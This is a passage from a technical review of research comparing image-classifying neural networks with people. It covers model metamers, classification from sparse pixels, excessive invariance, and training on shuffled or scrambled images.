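3. They calculated the mismatch, ‖*A* − *A*′‖ / ‖*A*‖, which is zero when the two responses are identical.
4. They worked out how a small change to each pixel would affect the mismatch, and adjusted all the pixels to reduce it. The network's weights stayed fixed.
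5. They repeated the adjustment 24,000 times.

Each stage of these networks depends only on the stages before it, so if one layer responds to both images in the same way, every later layer does too, including the class scores. Earlier layers can still respond differently. The set of metamers can therefore grow from layer to layer but never shrink. After average pooling in ResNet-50, for example, a metamer only has to reproduce 2,048 averages instead of 100,352 numbers.

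If a network ignored only what people ignore when they name objects, people would be able to name the object in every metamer. Some metamers are bound to be recognisable, since the original photograph itself produces exactly the response being matched. A metamer that people can't recognise shows that the network ignores something they need to name the object. Feather and colleagues didn't require a metamer to look identical to the photograph, because training a network only to name objects doesn't require it to preserve everything a person can see.

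### How well people recognised the metamers

The experiments used 400 ImageNet photographs in 16 classes, with about 20 people in each experiment. People saw a photograph or a metamer for 300 milliseconds, then a noise pattern, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Nobody saw the same photograph in two forms.

Feather and colleagues tested five standard networks trained on ImageNet and five from projects such as CLIP, trained on larger datasets. Metamers from early layers mostly looked like the original photographs, and people recognised them. For all ten networks, people recognised fewer metamers from later layers, and their accuracy at the last layers was close to the 6.25% expected from guessing. The network that had produced each metamer still classified it as well as the photograph. Many of these late-layer images looked like noise to people, and their wrong answers followed no reliable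 pattern.

Networks trained without labels gave similar results. So did networks trained on stylised images, whose metamers were no easier to recognise than those of ordinary networks. Stylised training raises shape bias, so a preference for texture can't be the main reason networks differ from people. Doshi and colleagues likewise found that stylised training did little to improve configural shape scores.

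Every version of adversarial training that Feather and colleagues tried made the metamers easier for people to recognise. Training with random changes of the same size, instead of changes designed to mislead the network, didn't have this effect. But people still recognised metamers from the late layers less well than photographs. They also had only 16 possible answers, so even a badly distorted image may have contained enough of a hint to choose correctly.

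The networks that best resisted misleading changes did not necessarily have the most recognisable metamers. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between resistance and recognisability was only 0.31, which could be due to chance. Two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally resistant, but people recognised the metamers of one much better. That version had added blurring before the steps that shrink the image, so that fine patterns didn't turn into false coarse ones. The blurring helped mainly in the middle layers. The other version had fixed filters that imitate the brain area V1, like those in VOneResNet-50.

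#### Quirks of single networks

Feather and colleagues tested each network's metamers on the other networks. Like people, the other networks generally failed to recognise metamers from the late layers of ResNet-50. Across 219 combinations of network and layer, people did best on the metamers that other networks also recognised best. Much of what a network ignores therefore seems to be peculiar to that network rather than common to all networks trained on the same task. Metamers of adversarially trained networks were also easier for other networks to recognise, so this training probably removes some of these quirks.

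*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this explanation. It extended the method to more networks, including a vision transformer, and again found that metamers from the late layers of single networks were unrecognisable. It then built images that matched several networks at once, by switching between the networks every few steps of the search. These images were easier to recognise.

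People might have quirks too. Feather and colleagues couldn't build metamers for a person, because that would require detailed access to the person's brain activity. They argue that recognition doesn't require such quirks, since changes to training and design reduced them in networks. Newer work approaches human metamers indirectly. *MAME* (2025) uses people's responses to guide the search for images. *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (Raina, Leite and colleagues, 2026) generates scenes from the kind of information people have after a few glances, sharp where they looked and blurred elsewhere.

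#### How far the search affects the result

A search finds only some of a network's metamers. *Foveated metamers of the early visual system*, which is about models of human vision, warns that the search method can strongly affect the outcome. Feather and colleagues tried several methods, and people still recognised the metamers poorly. Favouring smooth images helped, but less than adversarial training. The choice of method may therefore affect how strange the metamers look, but it's unlikely to explain why people can't recognise them.

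*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) searches for images that preserve a response while differing as much as possible from the photograph in the chosen layer, whereas a metamer matches the photograph's response in that layer as closely as possible. In a comparison based on 120 photographs, the method's images were farther from the originals than the natural images used as a baseline. The study also found that other networks could still recognise metamers of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 at every depth it tested, in line with the earlier results.

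A network can have metamers that people recognise and still differ from people in other respects. Feather and colleagues point out that a program that copied its input would pass their test, although it couldn't classify anything. According to studies summarised in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, adversarially trained networks still make different errors from people.

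Failing the test also has more than one possible explanation. Feather and colleagues suggest that people may not discard irrelevant information at all. The human visual system might represent an object's identity separately from its pose, so people can ignore the pose when naming a chair and still know which way it faces.

### Confident answers from 5% of the pixels

A network can also respond to real details that mean nothing to people. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) use "overinterpretation" to mean that a network treats parts of an image as strong evidence for a class even though those parts have no features meaningful to people. They looked for such cases by removing as much of each image as possible without lowering the network's confidence.

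A program removed pixels one at a time from CIFAR-10 images, which have 1,024 pixels each. At each step, it tried masking each remaining pixel in turn, then removed the one whose loss least reduced the network's confidence in its original answer. Eventually only 5% of the pixels, or about 51, were left, with their original colours and positions. The table shows how accurately networks trained on whole images classified these remnants.

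| Network | Whole images | 5% chosen by the program | 5% chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% |
| VGG-16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% |

The networks were slightly more confident on the chosen pixels than on the whole images, by 1 to 4 percentage points on average. Four people classified the remnants of 100 images that the networks had recognised with at least 99% confidence. They were right 19.2% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and about 94% for whole images in an earlier test. Carter and colleagues think colour explains why people did better than chance, since blue pixels suggest a ship, a bird or an aeroplane. People's accuracy rose steadily with the number of pixels left.

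Unlike the networks of Malik and colleagues, these networks were not specially trained on the altered images. But they had a different advantage over people, because the program chose the pixels by repeatedly testing them on the network. Pixels chosen by repeatedly testing them on a person might well suit people better.

Other networks also did badly on pixels chosen for a different network. One ResNet-18 classified images from the pixels chosen for it with 94.8% accuracy, but another ResNet-18, trained from different random weights, reached only 25.8% on the same pixels, not far above the human score. Most of the gap between people and the original network therefore reflects which pixels that network responds to, not a general ability of networks to recognize objects in scattered pixels.

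#### Do the pixels identify the class on their own?

Carter and colleagues then trained new networks on only the chosen pixels. These networks reached 92.5% to 95.0% accuracy on new images reduced in the same way, so the researchers concluded that the pixels contain real statistical clues to the class.

However, the choice of pixels may itself have revealed the image's class. If the program tended to keep pixels on the left for ships and on the right for trucks, a new network could learn the classes from the positions of the pixels, even if their colours were useless. Carter and colleagues selected the pixels using the network's own answer instead of the true label, but that answer was right for well over 90% of the images.

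Randomly chosen pixels can't leak the answer in this way. Networks trained on a random 5% of the pixels were right 50% to 54% of the time, so these pixels still hold a good deal of information, but not enough for anything near 95% accuracy.

#### Pizza without the pizza

For ImageNet, Carter and colleagues used a faster method that removes many pixels at a time. A network called Inception v3 needed only 9.1% of the pixels, on average, to remain at least 90% confident. In one picture of a pizza, these pixels lay mainly on the edge of the plate and the table behind it. In a picture of a giant panda they included bamboo, and in a picture of a traffic light they lay in the sky.

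The chosen pixels often clustered along the edges of the image, which Carter and colleagues interpret as heavy reliance on backgrounds. But on CIFAR-10, the faster method also favoured the edges while the slower one found different pixels that worked equally well, so the locations depend partly on the method. Different sets of pixels can each be enough for the same answer, and finding one set doesn't show that the network ignores the others when the whole image is present. Similarly, a network that tolerates a grid shuffle may still use the arrangement of the parts when the image is intact.

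### A different object with the same scores

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) produced images that people can clearly recognize as one object but that get the class scores of another. They built a network in which every step is reversible, so its output contains as many numbers as the input image. On ImageNet, 1,000 of these numbers are the class scores, and the network ignores the rest when classifying an image.

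If *s* stands for the class scores and *n* for the unused numbers, the network *F* turns an image *x* into the pair (*s*, *n*). Jacobsen and colleagues took the scores from one image and the unused numbers from another, and ran the network backwards:

new image = *F*⁻¹(*s* from image 1, *n* from image 2).

The new image looks like image 2, but the network gives it exactly the same 1,000 scores as image 1. The researchers could pair almost any visible content with almost any set of scores this way.

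The reversible network classified 70.5% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, about as many as a ResNet-18, so it wasn't unusually weak. Jacobsen and colleagues found the same kind of failure in a ResNet-152, which isn't reversible, by gradually changing images until the network gave them nearly the same scores as another image. They judged the results by eye and didn't test people, but this matters less than it would for noisy metamers because the objects are clearly visible.

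#### One pixel is enough

Jacobsen and colleagues trace the problem partly to the usual loss, −log *p*. Once a few cues reliably identify the class in the training images, using other cues barely lowers this loss further. To demonstrate this, they added a single pixel to images of handwritten digits, at a location that revealed the digit. A ResNet made no errors during training, but its error rate rose to 73.8% when the researchers removed the pixel from the test images, a change people would hardly notice.

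The reversible network had an error rate of 57.1% on the same test. Jacobsen and colleagues then added a second classifier that tried to read the digit from the unused numbers, and trained the main network to make this classifier fail. That pushed information about the digit out of the unused numbers, and the error rate dropped to 34.7%. Mixing the scores of one digit with the unused numbers of another now changed only the handwriting style.

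Ordinary training may neglect arrangement for the same reason when the blocks alone already identify the class.

### The trade-off between invariance and sensitivity

A classifier is too sensitive if a change to an image alters its answer but not people's, and too invariant if the change alters people's answer but not the classifier's. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) show in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that a common fix for excessive sensitivity can make a classifier too invariant.

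Engineers often train a network to keep its answer under every change smaller than some limit, such as a maximum change in the brightness of any pixel. But the size of a change doesn't determine whether it matters to a person. Suppose that a change of 0.3, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, can turn a handwritten 3 into a 5, while a different change of 0.4 leaves it a 3. A network trained to ignore changes up to 0.2 may still fail on the change of 0.4. A network that ignores every change up to 0.4 will still recognize that 3, but it will also call the 5 a 3, so no single limit solves both problems. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a measure of distance that always agrees with people would be as hard as building a perfect classifier.

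To test this, they altered handwritten digits so that people would read them differently. A program found a similar image of another digit, shifted or rotated it slightly to line it up with the original, and copied some of the differences into the original. Forty people then classified a mixture of altered and normal digits. When the program could change only a few pixels, typically about 25, at least 70% of people agreed on a new digit for 55 of 100 images.

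On images changed so that people read them differently, an ordinary network gave the same answer as people 80% of the time. Five networks designed to resist misleading changes did so only 27% to 58% of the time. When the changes altered the brightness of many pixels, even the ordinary network matched people's answers only a third to a half of the time, and the resistant networks again did worse.

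One network was mathematically guaranteed to keep the right answer on at least 87% of test images under any brightness change up to 0.4. On 100 images that a program altered within this limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on about 60%. On 50 images that one of the researchers altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof is correct, but it assumes that changes within the limit never alter the right answer.

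#### Why adversarial training helped with metamers

This can be reconciled with the finding that adversarial training makes metamers more recognisable, because the two studies ran different tests. Tramèr and colleagues measured final answers after limited changes to a digit, while Feather and colleagues built whole images from noise to match the activity in a layer. A network's internal responses can become less idiosyncratic while it still gives the same answer to two slightly different digits.

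The size of the changes used in training may matter as well. Some of the adversarially trained networks in the metamer experiments had learned to ignore brightness changes of up to 4/255 or 8/255 (about 0.016 or 0.031). The limit of 0.4 for the handwritten digits is more than ten times larger, and changes that large can easily turn one digit into another. But small limits don't avoid the trade-off entirely, since networks trained with limits below 0.1 were already more prone to excessive invariance than an ordinary network.

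Tramèr and colleagues reduced the problem by also shifting and rotating the digits during training. The resistant networks then agreed with people more often, though those trained with large limits still did worse than the ordinary network.

### Information that remains and information that networks discard

People and networks can disagree because an image still contains information that people can't use, or because the network discards information that people rely on.

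| Test | What people do | What networks do |
|---|---|---|
| Grid shuffle with small blocks | Often fail to recognise the object | Often stay accurate after training on shuffled images |
| 5% of the pixels (Carter and colleagues) | Are right 19% of the time | The network used to choose the pixels stays accurate, but others mostly fail |
| Metamers from late layers (Feather and colleagues) | Guess | The network used to build them stays accurate, but others mostly fail |
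| Mixed images (Jacobsen and colleagues) | See a different object | The scores stay the same |
| Altered digits (Tramèr and colleagues) | Read a different digit | Resistant networks often keep the old answer |

Grid shuffling, the pixel subsets, photographs with all their pixels shuffled and images scrambled for privacy mainly show how networks use the information that remains in a changed image. The network's answer is usually right, and it comes from colours or details in the original photograph. The mixed images and altered digits show that networks also discard information, at least when they compute their answers. A person can see the new object, but the network responds as if it weren't there.

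In a metamer, the network has discarded whatever makes the photograph recognisable to people, and the search has filled the image with a pattern that people can't interpret. Usually only one network recognises that pattern, whereas the fur or metal in a shuffled block can help many networks, and sometimes people, recognise the object. Metamers are therefore better evidence of a network's quirks than of what it has learned about objects.

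A network that gives both pictures in an object anagram the same answer is too invariant in the sense that both Jacobsen and colleagues and Tramèr and colleagues describe. The same trade-off applies, because training a network to ignore the order of the pieces would help it classify shuffled photographs but make it fail the anagrams.

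## Does ignoring arrangement make a classifier fragile?

A classifier is robust if it stays accurate when images change in ways that people cope with, such as noise, fog or a different drawing style. Shuffled photographs rarely occur outside experiments, so tolerance of them matters little in practice unless the features behind that tolerance fail on sketches or noisy photographs. Qin and colleagues argue that these features do fail, and train networks to stop relying on them. A later study reports better robustness from nearly the opposite method, which trains networks on scrambled images with their original labels.

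### A transformer trained only on shuffled images

Qin and colleagues divided images into blocks of one or more complete patches. Besides shuffling the blocks, they tried rotating each one in place by a random multiple of 90 degrees, and covering the centre of the image with blocks from its edge. Transformers trained on intact images stayed far above chance on these versions too.

This tolerance depends partly on keeping the patches whole. One transformer classified 84.1% of intact images correctly, 57.8% of images shuffled in 32-pixel blocks, and 32.9% of images shuffled in 24-pixel blocks, which cut through its 16-pixel patches. (The smaller blocks also make a finer grid, so the cuts may not explain the whole difference.) A comparable convolutional network reached only 9.2%.

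The ViT-B/16 transformer trained only on shuffled images scored only about 5 points lower than the ordinary model on intact ImageNet photographs. On ImageNet-R, which contains cartoons, paintings and other artistic renditions of ImageNet's classes, it scored 17 points lower, a loss of nearly half the ordinary model's accuracy.

A dog in a photograph has both fur and a dog's outline, so either cue can identify it. A cartoon dog may have flat colour instead of fur but usually keeps the outline. Learning the outline doesn't help a network trained only on shuffled images, so the network has few cues left when the fur is missing. Qin and colleagues call the features that survive shuffling and similar changes "useful but non-robust". In the cue-conflict test, their networks trained on altered images classified by texture 5 to 31 points more often than the ordinary model did.

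However, ImageNet-R accuracy also drops sharply for reasons unrelated to shuffling. In the same paper, a ViT-B/16 trained on about 14 million intact images scored 84.4% on ImageNet and 38.7% on ImageNet-R. The same design trained on only 1.3 million intact images scored 79.1% and 23.0%. The smaller training set therefore lowered accuracy by 5 and 16 points, almost the same losses as shuffling produced. The shuffled training clearly made the transformer worse at renditions, but a large loss on ImageNet-R isn't specific evidence that a network ignores arrangement.

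### Teaching a network to be unsure

Instead of keeping the original labels, Qin and colleagues propose negative augmentation, which uses altered images as examples of what should not count as evidence for the class. The network minimises

classification loss on intact images + λ × negative loss,

where λ sets the weight of the second term. They tried two main versions of the negative loss. If *x*′ is the altered version of image *x*, *p* is the network's list of class probabilities and *K* is the number of classes, the uniform loss is

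−(1/*K*) × [log *p*₁(*x*′) + log *p*₂(*x*′) + … + log *p_K*(*x*′)].

With 1,000 classes, the loss on a shuffled image is lowest, at 6.91, when the network gives every class a probability of 0.1%. If it gives "dog" 90% and splits the rest evenly, the loss rises to 9.20. Training therefore pushes the network toward equal probabilities for all classes on shuffled images.

The other version rewards the network for answering the two images differently:

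−‖*p*(*x*) − *p*(*x*′)‖.

Suppose the network assigns all its probability to "dog" for the intact image. The distance between its two outputs is about 1.00 if it spreads probability evenly across all classes for the shuffled image, and 1.41 if it assigns all of it to "cat". This loss therefore favours a confident wrong prediction over an uncertain one, which seems an odd way to train a classifier.

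The table gives accuracy for ViT-B/16 on intact photographs, on the corrupted photographs of ImageNet-C and on ImageNet-R.

| Training | Negative images and loss | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 77.6% | 50.8% | 20.3% |
| Standard | Rotated blocks, uniform | 78.2% | 52.4% | 21.4% |
| With Rand-Augment | None | 79.1% | 55.2% | 23.0% |
| With Rand-Augment | Shuffled blocks, uniform | 79.3% | 56.2% | 23.4% |
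| With Rand-Augment | Shuffled blocks, distance | 78.9% | 55.6% | 22.6% |
| With Rand-Augment, 14 million images | None | 84.4% | 67.2% | 38.7% |
| With Rand-Augment, 14 million images | Shuffled blocks, distance | 84.5% | 68.0% | 39.6% |

(Rand-Augment is a standard set of random changes that leave the object recognisable.)

Most of the gains from negative augmentation are about a point or less. In the setting that Qin and colleagues repeated four times, results varied by at most a few tenths of a point, so the gains there are probably real. Doubling the number of images processed at each step, without adding negative images, lowered accuracy, so the gains didn't come simply from processing more images. But the larger training set helped far more, raising accuracy by 12 points on ImageNet-C and almost 16 on ImageNet-R.

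Rotated blocks produced the largest gain on ImageNet-C in the table, from 50.8% to 52.4%. The blocks keep their original positions, so learning where the parts belong can't alone explain the gain. The network may instead learn to use the orientation of details, or how contours continue from one block to the next.

Qin and colleagues recommend a third version, which uses a contrastive loss. This loss pulls the representations of images from the same class together and pushes other images apart, with shuffled images as extra examples to push away. With Rand-Augment, the contrastive loss alone gave 57.6% on ImageNet-C and 24.7% on ImageNet-R. Adding shuffled images gave 57.8% and 24.7%, so almost all the improvement over ordinary training came from the contrastive loss. Using rotated blocks instead of shuffled images gave slightly better results, at 58.4% and 25.4%.

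All three losses reduced accuracy on the altered images to near chance. Qin and colleagues say this makes the transformers behave more like people, but that depends on the size of the blocks. The last stage of training used images shuffled on a 6 × 6 grid. People in the experiment by Burgert and colleagues kept about three quarters of their accuracy on such a grid, although they had only 16 classes to choose from. A network that scores near chance on these images is therefore less like a person than the original network was.

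### Pushing an image away from its own pieces

*Robust Contrastive Learning Using Negative Samples with Diminished Semantics* (Ge, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) applied the same idea to convolutional networks that learn without labels. Its main method cuts squares from random places in an image and tiles them into a new picture, which keeps fur and colour but usually destroys the object.

Suppose *z* is the network's representation of an image, *z*₊ that of an altered copy in which the object is still recognisable, *z*₋ that of the tiled pieces, and *z*₁, *z*₂, … those of other images. The loss is

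−log [*e*^(*z*·*z*₊/τ) / (*e*^(*z*·*z*₊/τ) + *e*^(α*z*·*z*₋/τ) + Σ *e*^(*z*·*z_n*/τ))],

where τ is a constant. The network lowers this loss by making *z* similar to *z*₊ and unlike everything else. A larger α penalises similarity to the tiled pieces more strongly.

The tiled pictures contain seams, so the network could reduce the loss just by detecting straight lines. Ge and colleagues varied the size of the pieces to discourage this. They also measured how similar each image's representation was to that of a seamless synthetic texture made from the same image. They hadn't used these textures in training. The average similarity fell from 0.41 to 0.19 at α = 3, so the network had learned to do more than detect seams.

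They tested the method on 100 ImageNet classes with MoCo-v2, a standard contrastive method, and averaged three runs.

| | Intact photographs | Corrupted photographs | Sketches | Renditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v2 | 77.9% | 43.1% | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| With tiled pieces, α = 2 | 79.4% | 45.1% | 31.8% | 34.8% |
| With tiled pieces, α = 3 | 75.6% | 44.5% | 34.0% | 36.9% |

The moderate penalty helped on every test. The stronger one helped more on sketches and renditions but lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs. Much of this drop seems to come from confusing similar classes. At α = 3, the network still recognised dogs as dogs 97.7% of the time, almost unchanged, but its accuracy at naming the breed fell from 72.9% to 67.6%. Fur texture helps distinguish breeds, so a network that avoids texture loses useful evidence.

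Ge and colleagues ran this experiment only once on the full thousand classes. The gains shrank to 0.3 points on photographs and 1.1 points each on sketches and renditions, and results on corrupted images barely changed.

Their method is nearly the reverse of PIRL, in which Misra and van der Maaten trained a model to give an image and its shuffled pieces similar representations. Both methods improved on their own baselines. PIRL's pieces are large, so each may still show a recognisable part. Matching an image to its pieces may therefore help when the pieces are large but do harm when they are small patches of texture.

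### Training on scrambled images with their original labels

In *Extreme Image Transformations Facilitate Robust Latent Object Representations*, Malik, Crowder and Mingolla (2023) used the transformations from their earlier work as training augmentation. They took a ResNet-50 and an EfficientNet-B0 trained on intact ImageNet photographs and trained them further on Caltech-256 (30,607 images in 256 object classes and one miscellaneous class). They trained each network on images altered by a single transformation, keeping the original labels. They then measured accuracy on intact images with three levels of Gaussian noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel.

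The table shows results for ResNet-50 after all its weights were adjusted. In the "half scrambled" rows, each pixel had a 50% chance of being moved.

| Training images | Weak noise | Medium noise | Strong noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untransformed | 74.5% | 47.3% | 6.7% |
| Grid shuffle, 112-pixel blocks | 73.1% | 45.0% | 7.2% |
| Grid shuffle, 56-pixel blocks | 66.1% | 37.2% | 4.7% |
| Grid shuffle, 14-pixel blocks | 15.1% | 8.7% | 1.4% |
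| Pixels half scrambled across the image | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.0% |
| Pixels half scrambled inside 112-pixel blocks | 73.9% | 69.9% | 46.7% |
| Same, with the blocks also shuffled | 70.3% | 65.5% | 44.3% |

Scrambling pixels raised accuracy far more than grid shuffling did at medium and strong noise. With grid shuffling, ResNet-50 gained only half a point at strong noise when the blocks were largest, which could be chance, and it did worse than the baseline at every noise level when they were smaller. Shuffling large blocks raised EfficientNet-B0's accuracy at medium noise from 4.7% to 9.9%, while scrambling pixels inside blocks of that size raised it to 67.1%.

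The simplest explanation is that the networks learned to handle noise by training on half-scrambled pictures, which look noisy. EfficientNet-B0 was even slightly more accurate with medium noise than with weak noise (67.1% against 64.9%), as one would expect if it had specialised in noisy pictures. Earlier, *PatchShuffle Regularization* scrambled pixels inside small blocks in a small share of the training images and reported a gain of more than 20 points on handwritten digits with salt-and-pepper noise.

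The choice of test also favoured the method. Malik and colleagues first compared five corruptions, including fog, snow and blur, and chose Gaussian noise because their transformed networks did best on it with Caltech-256. They then used medium noise to decide when to stop training. The baseline had the same stopping rule, so the rule doesn't explain the gap, but the results are little evidence of how the method handles fog or snow. Malik and colleagues describe the noise as an adversarial attack, although random noise isn't designed to mislead a particular network. They also don't report accuracy on clean images, so we can't tell whether the training lowers it.

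### Do the two recipes conflict?

The findings conflict much less when grid shuffling and pixel scrambling are considered separately. Qin and colleagues found that training only on shuffled blocks with the original labels made a transformer worse at classifying renditions. Malik and colleagues found that the same kind of training usually left ResNet-50 no better, or much worse, on noisy images. Their large gains came from damaging the fine detail inside the blocks, which negative augmentation doesn't do.

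Block size matters even when the pixels are half scrambled. At medium noise, shuffling the blocks as well lowered ResNet-50's score by about 4 points with 112-pixel blocks, 23 with 56-pixel blocks and 42 with 14-pixel blocks. Training on finely shuffled pictures evidently prepared this network badly for intact ones. Qin and colleagues' transformer did much better with the same change, but it was trained on far more images, and the shuffling didn't split any of its patches.

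In theory, negative augmentation and training on shuffled images with their original labels also need not conflict, because a network that trains on both intact and shuffled images can use the seams to learn a separate rule for each. On shuffled images, the uniform loss trains the network to be unsure, while keeping the original labels trains it to name the class. On intact images, the best answer is the same under both recipes because the classification loss is the same. Either recipe can affect intact images only because the same weights process both kinds, which may be one reason the gains from negative augmentation are so small.

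A fair comparison would start from one network and train copies of it for equally long, on intact images plus one of the following:

- more intact images, as a control
- shuffled images with their original labels
- the same shuffled images with the uniform loss
- images with scrambled pixels and their original labels.

The experimenters would then test each copy on the same clean and corrupted photographs, sketches and renditions. They would choose settings using clean images only, and repeat the training several times. Neither study mixed intact images with shuffled ones that kept their original labels, the version engineers would be most likely to use.

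#### The closest later test

In *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025) didn't run this comparison, but they trained a ResNet-101 and a ViT-B/16 only on ImageNet photographs shuffled in 28-pixel blocks, and two more models on stylised photographs. The table shows accuracy on 1,200 intact images in 16 classes, and the average accuracy that remained after changes to contrast, filtering and two kinds of noise.

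| Network | Training images | Intact | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Ordinary | 98.9% | 66.5% |
| ResNet-101 | Shuffled | 95.1% | 37.6% |
| ResNet-101 | Stylised | 87.5% | 63.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | Ordinary | 99.4% | 73.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | Shuffled | 92.3% | 44.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | Stylised | 91.6% | 67.2% |

Other developers trained the ordinary networks with different settings, so the fairest comparison is between the networks trained on shuffled images and those trained on stylised images. The networks trained on shuffled images did better on intact images but lost far more accuracy when the images were corrupted. This supports Qin and colleagues' finding and extends it to a convolutional network and to other kinds of change.

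Stylised training gave the ResNet-101 a shape bias of 82.5%, compared with 18.1% for the ordinary one, but didn't make it more robust. Heinert and colleagues report that *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) also found shape bias and robustness to be partly independent. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) warns that augmentation can raise both without one causing the other. How much a classifier uses arrangement may be a better guide to its robustness than shape bias, since the configural shape score correlates with robustness to noise, but that correlation doesn't establish cause either.

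#### Tolerant networks are often robust

Tolerance of shuffling does not appear to be a weakness in itself. Among 43 networks that other developers had trained in various ways, Heinert and colleagues found that those most tolerant of shuffling tended to be the least fragile. Accuracy on photographs shuffled on an 8 × 8 grid ranged from 18.6% for Inception v3 to 97.3% for EVA-02-L, a large transformer. EVA-02-L also kept the most accuracy under corruption, 80.3%, compared with 57.3% for Inception v3.

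They also combined two accuracies into one score:

(*accuracy with texture removed* + *accuracy on scrambled images*) / (2 × *accuracy on intact images*).

The scrambled images consisted of 32 irregular cells, each filled with a random piece of the photograph. A score based on both tolerance of scrambling and accuracy with texture removed ranked the networks in almost the same order as their robustness did (a rank correlation of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match). The correlation was 0.89 for accuracy with texture removed alone, so including tolerance of scrambling improved the prediction. Some of the correlation probably reflects general ability, because a network with more capacity and training data tends to do better on all the tests.

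A network that tolerates shuffling may still use arrangement. The fragile networks are the ones trained only on shuffled blocks, where learning the arrangement would not have helped.

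## Do these results refute the claim that models classify images as people do?

The claim that a model classifies images as people do can mean at least four things: that the model is as accurate as people, that it makes the same errors, that it uses the same features, or that it has the same invariances. Having the same invariances means that the model's answers and people's answers stay the same under the same changes to an image. A model can match people in one of these respects and not in another, so whether the grid shuffling results count against the claim depends on which meaning is intended.

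The claim about accuracy has held for years on ordinary photographs. Geirhos and colleagues wrote in 2021 that models routinely matched or outperformed people on test images similar to their training images.

The claim about errors is part of a larger debate about whether deep networks are the best models of biological vision. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues argue against that view in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*. They say it is based partly on the finding that deep networks predict people's patterns of error better than other models do.

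Claims about features often rest on comparisons with the brain. The Brain-Score benchmark ranks networks partly by how well their internal activity predicts the activity of nerve cells in primates looking at the same images. Its developers built CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections that scored higher than any earlier network. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, quote the developers' description of CORnet-S as the "current best model of the primate ventral visual stream", the pathway from V1 to the temporal lobe.

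Other claims about features rely on shape. Engstrom and colleagues described adversarial training as "inducing a human prior over the features that models are able to learn". The 2021 study by Geirhos and colleagues, which quotes this passage, found that adversarial training gave networks a much stronger shape bias. But the same networks became more vulnerable to random distortions, and their accuracy dropped by 50% on images rotated by 90 degrees. A network can therefore become more like people in its shape bias while becoming less like them in its robustness.

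The claim about invariances is in the title of a 2016 paper by Kheradpisheh and colleagues, *Deep networks can resemble human feed-forward vision in invariant object recognition*. "Feed-forward" refers to the first rapid pass of visual processing, before feedback from later stages.

### The argument from shuffling

Malik and colleagues direct their results at networks that researchers present as models of primate brain activity and human performance. They conclude that these networks succeed by exploiting low-level features in a way that people do not. The argument can be set out as follows:

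1. Grid shuffling with small blocks makes people much less accurate.
2. It hardly changes the accuracy of some networks.
3. If those networks classified images as people do, shuffling would lower their accuracy about as much as it lowers people's.
4. Therefore, those networks do not classify images as people do.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but whether premise 3 is true depends on the version of the claim. The argument would refute the claim that models and people are equally accurate on all images, but hardly anyone makes that claim. It doesn't refute the claim that they are equally accurate on intact photographs, because that implies nothing about shuffled ones.

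The results also count against the claim that models and people make the same errors, but only for shuffled images. If a network is right on 85% of a set of shuffled images and people are right on 35%, they must differ on at least half of the set. They could still misclassify the same intact images.

The claim that models and people use the same features is harder to refute. A network that classifies shuffled images well must be able to use the contents of the blocks, but people may use the same local features less effectively, or together with their arrangement.

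The argument bears most directly on invariances. If a change to an image alters people's answers but not a network's, then by definition people and the network differ in their invariances. Accuracy is only indirect evidence of such a difference.

### Unequal practice

The best evidence for premise 2 comes from networks that Malik and colleagues trained on shuffled images, whereas people had only 11 practice images. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) analyses such comparisons using psychologists' distinction between competence, what a system knows or can do in principle, and performance, what it does in a particular test. For example, babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at objects that seem to float. They may drop toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they lack knowledge.

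Firestone argues that researchers should make similar allowances when they compare people with machines. He gives three ways to do so and illustrates each with an experiment.

- **Give machines human limits.** Elsayed and colleagues designed misleading changes to images that had to fool several networks with a simple model of the retina in front of them. When they altered a cat to look like a dog to these networks, people who saw the picture briefly also tended to call it a dog.
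- **Give people machine limits.** Some networks confidently label patterns that look meaningless to people, such as one they call a crossword puzzle. Zhou and Firestone asked people to choose from labels available to the network, and people picked the network's label more often than chance would predict.
- **Adapt the task to each.** A fair test may need different images for people and machines, just as psychologists reward rats with water and adults with money.

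Blurring images is a simple way to give a network limits like those of human vision. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) found that removing fine detail brings models' behaviour closer to people's.

A study of small image crops shows why the third condition matters. Ullman and colleagues cropped photographs or reduced their resolution until most people could no longer identify the object. The final reduction lowered people's accuracy by 71 percentage points on average, but lowered that of machine vision programs by only 14. The researchers concluded that people use features that the programs lack. But they had selected the crops by testing people. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) describes a later experiment with crops selected for a network, in which the network's accuracy fell fairly sharply and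 people's fell little.

The choice of blocks in a grid shuffle can create a similar imbalance. Shuffling 16-pixel blocks leaves every patch of a standard vision transformer whole, but it may cut through an eye that a person would have recognised.

Practice is easier to equalise between people and networks. Burgert and colleagues showed the same shuffled images to people and to networks trained on intact photographs. ResNet-50 with basic training lost far more of its accuracy than people did, so premise 2 is false for that network.

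Unequal practice can't explain everything, though. A vision transformer without position embeddings gives the same answer for every order of its patches, however it was trained, whereas people can see a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. We can therefore conclude that networks like this don't share people's invariances without comparing accuracy.

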